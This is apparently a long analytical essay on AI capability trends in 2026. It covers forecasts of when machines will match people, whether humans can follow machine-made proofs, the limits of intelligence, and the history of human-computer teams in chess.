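People have also lost the advantage of learning from fewer attempts, which ARC Prize had expected them to keep even after machines could finish the games. In a run that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

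People were still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried. For the same money, ARC Prize could have paid for almost 1,500 human attempts, and the benchmark has only hundreds of games. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real problems lack, and ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

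Machine vision is also improving quickly. On the picture questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got every version right every time in 73.9% of question groups, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in 90.2%. The figure rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. All four models came out after the end of July 2026, so these gains took less than four months. GPT-6.2 Astra failed on over 60% fewer groups than GPT-6 Astra, and a few more reductions of that size would nearly eliminate this weakness.

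Software ability has grown faster than at least one well-informed observer expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. The time horizon reported in November is a work week, or about 40 hours.

There is only rough evidence that machines' judgment is improving. METR rated models' attempts at designing evaluations "clearly below the bar" a year ago, and Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". A doubling time can't be calculated from two verbal grades, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. If training on checkable tasks also improves judgment, people may lose their lead in it about as quickly as they lost their lead in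 the puzzle games. If models have to learn judgment from the results of their decisions, and those results take years to arrive, the lead could last much longer.

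## When do forecasters expect machines to match people at everything?

Current forecasts of when machines will match people at all mental work run from 2027 to the 2050s, and in one large survey, the forecast for automating every occupation was 2116. Forecasters disagree about the speed of progress, but they also use different methods and mean different things by "match".

### Early deadlines

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon was generalising from a few early programs, some his own, that proved theorems and played chess. In the same year, Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before 2000. Both predictions were clearly wrong. Vinge's thirty-year deadline for greater-than-human intelligence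 passed in 2023, but he also said he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and that prediction is still open.

Moravec expected robots with human intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, so it is too early to judge that forecast. By his own account, he changed his dates for the hardware several times. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain's computing power in about ten years. When nobody started one, he moved the date to about 2000, for a supercomputer. In the mid-1980s he predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he settled on a $1,000 computer by about 2030.

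Over about two decades, he moved his predicted date back by more than forty years. In that time he also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, but by his own figures the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, so this explains only about ten years of the delay. The rest came about because he no longer expected anyone to pay for a huge machine. At today's chip prices, his last predicted date looks about right.

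### Extrapolating hardware

Hardware forecasts combine the trend in the price of computing with an estimate of how much computing a brain does. Their weakest point is software, because they give no estimate of when anyone will know how to use the hardware.

In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier published by Edge, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware for human-level AI by 2020, the software to follow around 2030, and machine intelligence to dominate biological intelligence by perhaps 2040 or 2050. In 2005 he settled on 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* in 2024.

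Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 because he projects that the computers built in that year alone will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts objects that he doesn't explain why a billionfold lead should count as a singularity when parity in the early 2030s doesn't. He also argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so people would understand the brain well enough to develop the software in time. Developers instead built today's AI by training it on data, with little help from brain scans. If human-level AI does arrive by 2029, his date will have been right even though he was largely wrong about how people would build it.

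Kurzweil's 2029 prediction is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. He tied it to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. A machine could pass the test and still be unable to run a company or repair a boiler.

His record on shorter-term predictions is mixed. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers graded 172 predictions for 2009 from his *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Nine volunteers working directly with the organiser rated 42% of them true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil credited himself with 127 out of 147, or 86%. When 34 volunteers later graded 105 of his predictions for 2019, about half of their verdicts were a plain "false".

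Some of the gap comes from how people count predictions. The graders treated "intelligent roads are in use" and "local roads are still mostly conventional" as two predictions, and one of them marked the first false and the second trivially true. Many of the predictions were also vague enough that a lenient grader and a strict one could score them differently. Even so, the difference between 86% and 42% is too large to trust his own grading. One reader of the assessment thought that his predictions about software, such as speech recognition and automatic translation, had done much better than those about hardware and biology. That is a weak reason to take the 2029 date more seriously than his overall score suggests.

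### Extrapolating benchmarks

A forecaster can extend a trend in machines' performance instead of counting operations. This avoids having to estimate how much computing a brain does, but it requires a threshold score at which a machine counts as equal to a person.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has tried this with METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. According to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months. One reason was that he changed the threshold. He had required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With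 a horizon that doubles every four months, the change alone brings the date forward by

4 × log₂3 ≈ 6 months.

So a threefold error in the threshold hardly matters if the trend is a steady exponential. In August, the project itself raised a bigger worry, that no finite time horizon may be enough. The tasks also all involve software. *METR Time Horizons* points out that models could reach the top of such a benchmark without being able to do everything else, and that the fast pace of recent years may not last.

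Forecasters also have to choose which kind of curve to fit to past scores. A straight line and an accelerating curve can fit the same scores about equally well but reach a distant threshold many years apart. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models.

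### Modelling automated research

If AI speeds up AI research, extending past trends will give dates that are too late. The AI Futures Project therefore models the speed-up directly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u now, its excess over 1 doubles every d months, and the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

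d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20, which give 5 × log₂19 ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the number comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR study, which METR thinks is biased low | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
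| 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

The authors think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the uplift. But even the lowest figure gives a date only two years later than Kokotajlo's, if the uplift keeps growing at the rate he assumes.

In November the project brought its forecasts forward sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

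These forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates are close, but several of the methods use the same METR report or Anthropic's figures about itself, so they are much less independent than they appear. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

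The group's forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Their more cautious model then missed the acceleration that METR estimated in November. They deserve credit for publishing numbers that others can check, but the size of the model's error over the last three months is reason to doubt its forecasts for the next year.

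### Asking experts

Surveys of experts can reflect considerations that no model includes, such as regulation and the difficulty of jobs that have no benchmark. But hardly anyone has had practice at forecasting AI decades ahead and finding out whether they were right. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had led a well-known 2012 analysis to conclude that experts' dates for AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the error produced that result.

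The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). There, they forecast geopolitical events over much shorter periods than forecasts about machines matching people at everything.

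The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when the panel expects AI to outperform top professionals at non-physical work. In answers given from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. To meet the milestone, a commercially available AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

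These dates assume that the milestone arrives. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If it does arrive, the same survey puts the chance at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would reach even odds overall around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8). They would also see a 20% overall chance by 2039, which makes early arrival much more likely than a reader might assume from the 2050 date alone.

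The panel has so far been too cautious about near-term progress. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. If it has doubled every 3.6 months since May, as the 50% horizon has, it passed eight hours around October 2026.

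In an earlier wave, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance and the most pessimistic quarter 30%. AI solved or substantially helped solve one in September 2026.

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports on a larger but older survey, in which AI Impacts and its university partners questioned 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the researchers answered in 2023.

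In Anthropic's study *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults from an online panel, both questioned in August. The staff see the newest models every day, but they also have a financial and personal stake in those models succeeding.

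| Who | When asked | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
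| Anthropic staff | August 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
| US adults | August 2026 | The same | 39% say by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

### Why the answers are decades apart

The first two rows come from the same survey, and they contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. People asked about tasks may think of separate chores, while "every occupation" probably brings to mind a surgeon or a judge. The change of wording moved the median by more than the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute.

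The forecasts also differ partly because they define their milestones differently. A Nobel-level discovery takes one brilliant success, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone requires AI to beat strong professionals in every desk job. That AI must also be on sale at a reasonable price, while the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher could be used only inside the company that built it. But companies usually release models within months, so the requirement that the AI be on sale can explain only a small part of a gap of more than twenty years.

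Confusion between ability and adoption could explain more. AI Impacts and Anthropic both asked when machines would be able to do the work, whether or not anyone used them for it. Respondents who instead imagined hospitals and courts replacing their staff would give later dates. Even careful forecasters can misread a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because the institute had asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, then misread their answers as ordinary probabilities.

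At the current pace of progress, the date of a poll matters a great deal. The AI Impacts respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results and METR's November update. When Anthropic's pollsters repeated their questions in late September, after the Navier–Stokes result, the share of US adults expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Opinion can also reverse direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that only one of the forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

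The median forecasts of around 2050 are probably too late for mental work, because the forecasters who made them have already underestimated early progress. The forecasts of 2027 are based on more recent evidence, but most of it concerns programming and AI research at one company. For those forecasts to be right, that progress would have to spread to every white-collar job within about a year, including work that depends on judgment, where there is the least evidence of improvement. A date between the two, in the late 2020s or the 2030s, looks more likely than either.

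## Are there ideas that machines could have and people could never follow?

Machines could surpass people at all mental work and still explain their discoveries to them, as a professor explains a theorem to students who could not have proved it. The physicist David Deutsch thinks this will always be possible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that an AI would be one too, so it would not differ from people in kind.

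### From computing to understanding

The argument has roughly six steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls this the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.
2. Every mind, whether brain or machine, is a physical process.
3. A person with pencil and paper can do everything a universal computer does, because each step only involves reading a symbol, looking up a rule and writing another symbol.
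4. A person can therefore reproduce the workings of any other mind, so minds differ only in speed and memory.
5. People can add speed and memory. *Humans As Universal Turing Machines* notes that they have been doing so since they began using numbers and writing.
6. So people can understand whatever any other mind can understand.

The last step is the weak one, because it is possible to carry out a computation without understanding it. The essay on Deutsch's universal explainers gives the example of a kindergartner who learns the few symbol manipulations that make up every computation. The child could then perform any computation with no idea what it was for.

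Time is the other problem. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person doing one operation a second would need 32 million years to reproduce one second of someone else's thinking. Even reading can take too long. A proof with a billion steps, at one step per second, takes

10⁹ / (60 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 32 years

without sleep, or 95 years at eight hours a day. The reader would have forgotten the beginning long before reaching the end. A machine that reads a million times faster would finish in 17 minutes.

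Deutsch answers that people could get more memory and computing power. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that radical augmentation would create a different kind of intelligence. Either way, Deutsch's answer doesn't apply to people thinking unaided.

Deutsch may not rely on the computer argument alone. A commenter in a discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that he treats being a universal computer and being a universal explainer as separate claims. If so, the second claim needs its own evidence. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host challenged Deutsch with a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. Deutsch holds that people differ in what they have learned, not in intelligence. A lack of learning may well explain the deposit slips, but if every failure to understand counts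 as missing knowledge, no observation could show that he is wrong.

### Chimpanzees and closed minds

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch compares this view to belief in the supernatural. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* agrees with Rees, because natural selection designed people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That argument is weak, since people discovered natural selection without being designed to do so.

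Bostrom uses a similar comparison with animals to explain what he calls quality superintelligence, a mind that is at least as fast as a human one and vastly smarter. But chimpanzees lack language, so nobody can give them even a rough explanation of quantum theory. A person who doesn't follow an explanation can ask for smaller steps, write them down and learn a new word that stands for many of them. Students now learn in a term the calculus that took Newton and Leibniz years to invent.

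Language doesn't guarantee that people can follow every idea. Some ideas might require a person to keep too many parts in mind at once, and nobody knows whether clever definitions can always reduce the number.

Some short theorems have only proofs that are far too long for anyone to read. To see why, suppose a formula could use the length of any provable statement to give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then find out whether any mathematical statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this in general, so the shortest proofs of some theorems must exceed any limit such a formula could set. But a long proof may contain no difficult idea, just as multiplying two billion-digit numbers takes a huge number of simple steps.

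The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that human minds are "cognitively closed" to some answers, including how the brain produces consciousness and whether people have free will. He thinks these questions have ordinary scientific answers that people's mental limits keep them from reaching. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that he confuses being unable to represent an answer at all with being able to write it down and use it but never feeling that one grasps it. They argue that McGinn's examples support at most the claim that people would never feel they grasp these answers, and that he concludes people can't represent them only by shifting the meaning of "understanding".

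*The end of science?* (2020) goes further and asks believers in permanent mysteries to show that no combination of mind-extending tools could bring people any closer to an answer. No one could show this, because no one can list every possible tool. Deutsch's side has the same problem, since people can't inspect ideas they are unable to have. Machine-made proofs offer a better test, because the ideas already exist and people can try to follow them.

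### How people coped with the proofs of 2026

Mathematicians understood some of the autumn's results very quickly. OpenAI announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Two days later, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, which gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make the idea clearer. Within four weeks of the announcement, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026), by Siggy, a blogger with a physics PhD, outlined the argument for general readers.

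The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture took longer to understand. The conjecture concerns systems of equations in which some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, and it holds that finding an assignment that satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly. OpenAI's proof came out on 6 October among hundreds of other results. Aaronson (2026) reports that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the central construction "some alien craziness" on the first night. By the end of the month she had given two whiteboard talks on it and could describe the new idea as a particular error-correcting code with a test for noise.

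The proof went from alien craziness to a whiteboard talk in three weeks, which is good evidence against a permanent barrier to human understanding. But Moshkovitz is one of the best-prepared people in the world for this proof, and even working with other leading experts, she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Part of the trouble was bad writing. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Anthropic's Claude for a clearer version and got one.

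The Riemann hypothesis is the hardest case so far. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that others ran the code successfully within hours, but nobody yet understood its many steps. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

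One person reading a line a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would take 142 years to read the proof's 17 million lines. A hundred people could split the work and finish in about a year and a half, but each would have read only a hundredth of the proof.

However, the number of lines exaggerates the difficulty, because formal proofs spell out every detail and so are longer than ordinary ones. Mathematicians call the ratio of the two lengths the de Bruijn factor, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Alpöge said that a version in ordinary language ran to 60,000 pages, most of it probably unnecessary, and that his earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke. On the day of his announcement, a 940-page proposed proof by Alessandro Masullo also appeared, written without AI. Number theorists were still checking it in late November. If it holds up, the theorem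 can be proved in a way that people can follow.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador writes that the AI proof seems to have needed no new kind of mathematics, and he compares the approach to Deep Blue's search through chess moves. Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automated analysis, so this is only a first impression. It does match the account in *Even more on AI and math* by a researcher whose open problem an AI solved. The researcher describes a proof that continued well past the point where most people would have stopped to look for something simpler. *The end of inquiry?* asks whether reaching the limits of human thought would feel like hitting a brick wall or sinking slowly into a swamp, and these proofs look much more like the swamp.

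Other machine proofs have been easy to follow. When an OpenAI model settled the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry in May, experts called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen found that the AI solution to one of his favourite problems started where his 2016 paper had left off.

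Human effort explains much of the difference. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking AI-assisted arguments about fluids, and that Buckmaster had explained the key ideas to him over the phone. In November, Tao ranked three new results by how well "digested" they were in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He put the result about the Euler equations of fluid flow first, for which the team had written a human-readable proof, and the result about the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last.

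The immediate problem is a shortage of time. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting the community to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory with "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI has greatly sped up the first two, and Tao expects it to improve at the third. But he thinks the last two depend on slow agreement between people, and that AI could make explanations too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of struggle, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down.

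OpenAI's October release covered 372 problems. If each took one team three weeks, as Unique Games did, the team would need more than 21 years to get through them all. Aaronson says the model used about three hours of computing per solved problem. Mathematicians have many teams and don't need to understand everything, but machines could easily produce proofs faster than all the teams together can absorb them.

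In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede avoid the problem by arguing that a real proof must, by definition, be intelligible and give people insight. That is a fair account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but the theorem is no less true without that insight, and anyone can now build on it without knowing why it holds.

### What more intelligence can't buy

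Some problems may be too hard for any mind, which would limit how far ahead of people machines can get. When the best way to solve a problem is to try every combination of n yes-or-no choices, greater intelligence helps little. The search takes 2ⁿ steps, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time (2²⁰ ≈ 10⁶).

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis weakens this argument, because other unproven limits could also be wrong. In October, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman used a crucial idea from an Anthropic model to disprove a half-century-old conjecture about how fast a computer can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The conjectured minimum was about n² steps for n numbers, and the new method takes n^1.9992.

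Neither result changes much in practice. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n². *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method for 3-SAT beats trying every combination only above 10^10,000 variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that the refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

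The Unique Games proof strengthens the case for limits. It implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard technique does. Unless P equals NP, which few experts believe, no mind will ever have a fast method that always does this. But these limits concern the worst cases. Delivery companies plan good routes every day without solving the general problem, and a smarter machine could plan better ones.

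Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit. In weather, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more accurately allows ten more doublings, which adds only 20 days of useful forecast. Thinking harder about the same measurements adds even less. The autumn's results don't change this. Days before OpenAI's solution, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model weather or climate, because the abilities and limits of existing methods are already well understood.

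Experiments also take time. If a drug's side effects appear after ten years, someone has to wait ten years to see them. A cleverer researcher could save a lot of time by choosing better experiments, running many at once and learning more from each. We can't estimate how much from mathematics, because mathematicians don't have to wait for anything to grow, heal or wear out.

### The Arctic and the nardoo cake

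People made up for the slowness of experiments by passing on the results. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) argues that this cumulative culture explains human success better than individual intelligence does. In 1846, two well-equipped British ships got stuck in the ice off King William Island, and everyone aboard eventually died in a place that the local Inuit considered rich in resources. About fifty years later, Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Inuit taught him how.

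Children seem to be made for this kind of learning. In one experiment, researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, tines down, so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over, while the children mostly copied the bad technique. Levy is probably right that a lone genius would achieve little, but he goes too far in concluding that raw human intelligence is not much more impressive than a gorilla's, since gorillas that grow up among people still don't learn to read.

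Levy inferred that an AI relying on processing power alone might be much less formidable than people fear. Developers took the other route he considered and trained models on the written record of human culture. As Tao notes, AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries. So culture now gives people an advantage over machines only through skills and knowledge that nobody has recorded. Levy also expected machines to improve on culture once they had it.

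He hoped that people would benefit because inventions spread, even between rival groups. People don't have to understand an invention to use it. Many food taboos protect people who can't explain the danger, and a machine's idea could enter human culture in the same way, as a recipe that works. The risk is that users won't know which parts of the recipe matter. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills copied the Aboriginal method of making cakes from nardoo seeds, but left out the roasting. The cakes filled their stomachs while depriving them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

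Levy also hoped that machines would value people for their different opinions. Groups reason better when members start from different assumptions, because each member quickly spots the flaws in someone else's favourite theory. He admitted that machines might learn to simulate this diversity. Models from different companies share failures, which suggests that they don't yet do it reliably.

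## Does a person still improve the result when the machine is better?

A person who is right less often than a machine can still improve its results if they correct more of its answers than they spoil. Suppose a machine gets 95 of 100 cases right. A person reviews its answers and corrects 3 of the 5 errors, but also changes 4 right answers to wrong ones. Together they get 95 + 3 − 4 = 94 right, one fewer than the machine alone, even though the person corrected most of its errors.

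### When overriding helps

Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The team's score is

a + c(1 − a) − sa,

so the team beats the machine only if c(1 − a) is greater than sa, which means

c/s > a/(1 − a).

At 95% accuracy, the right-hand side is 19, so the person must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. In the example, c is 3/5 and s is 4/95, a ratio of about 14. The same person would be a real help to a weaker machine:

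| Machine alone | Ratio c/s needed | Team with the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 88.6% |
| 90% | 9 | 92.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 94.0% |
| 99% | 99 | 95.4% |

This person stops helping once the machine passes about 93%, even though their own skills have not declined. In practice this would probably happen sooner, because a better machine's remaining errors tend to be harder to spot.

Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override the machine. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, the machine is right 95% of the time, the unaided person is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then only the machine is right in 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%, so the machine is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. To do better than always deferring, the person needs extra evidence that the machine is wrong in a particular case, such as knowing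 that a patient's file leaves out a drug the patient takes.

### Chess since 1997

Chess players have worked with machines stronger than themselves for longer than almost anyone. In 1998, the year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, where each player could consult a computer. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

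Freestyle tournaments then let people enter online with any help they liked. Kasparov writes that in one held in 2005, human-machine teams, which players call centaurs, dominated even the strongest computers. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop outplayed Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters because they were better at directing their machines to analyze the right positions deeply.

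People needed time to be useful, though. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that a team running Hydra won the next big event, in April 2006, and that the program Rybka, playing without human help, came third among about 150 participants. Players had 45 minutes each plus 5 seconds a move. The organisers planned a slower pace for the following tournament so that people could contribute more.

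*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan, compares the moves in eight freestyle events from 2005 to 2008 with those of computers playing alone in the same years. Regan evaluated both sets of moves with a stronger program from 2013. Of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's top choice, 85 came from freestyle. But when he ranked performances by the average size of their mistakes, freestyle took slightly less than half of the top places. The freestyle teams probably had an advantage in this period, but not an overwhelming one.

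In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that the advantage of human-machine teams in chess might be ending. He wrote that the best teams had beaten programs around 2008 at 90 minutes a game, but that some players now doubted whether people added anything at that speed. People still helped at a day per move. They could steer the search away from bad lines, manage the clock and set traps for a program whose habits they knew. They could also notice where two programs' analyses differed and have both search deeper, which Cowen expected to remain useful longest.

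A 2014 chess tournament tested this directly by letting its 30 entrants choose in each round whether to play as a human-machine team or let a program play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against unaided programs, the teams had won 24, lost 13 and drawn 59, which gave them 55.7% of the points and an advantage of about 40 rating points. This is only modest evidence that people improved the result, since two equally strong sides would produce a gap in wins at least that large about one time in ten.

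One game from that event shows that a person could help by comparing programs, because a player who failed to do so missed a win. He trusted his programs when they rated a promising attack as no better than a draw, and he settled for an equal ending. The attack was winning, and his opponent had noticed this by watching a different program. In later tests, one popular program took 80 minutes to show any advantage in the attack, while another found the winning move in three minutes.

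The advantage had disappeared by 2017. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, Ozymandias, who took part in that year's largest freestyle event, calculated everyone's performance rating after 20 rounds. If we exclude an entrant who had played only one game, two programs led with ratings of 2600 and 2594, followed by a team on 2589. The difference is far too small to mean anything, especially as almost nine in ten games were draws.

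After the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Marginal Revolution's *Is the age of man-machine cooperation over in chess?* (2018) concluded that people no longer improved the machine's play, at least for the time being. Its author, Tyler Cowen, thought people might return as referees once several programs of that strength existed and disagreed. Such programs did later disagree, but Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that another program now chooses between them.

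### A world title decided by draws

Correspondence chess gives people their best chance to improve the result, because they have days to think about each move and may use computers. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes a move he prepared for a game in 2017. People and programs had overlooked it because at first glance it loses a piece. He says that new programs based on neural networks have since made such discoveries very difficult. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two wins, one due to a clerical error, whereas the winner of the fifth had twelve more wins than losses.

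The 33rd final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins came about because one player died. Ten players shared the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) shows that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished by August 2026, all of them draws. Draws now make up about 98% of games in many correspondence events, and *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes a test of a scoring system that would give different points for different kinds of draw.

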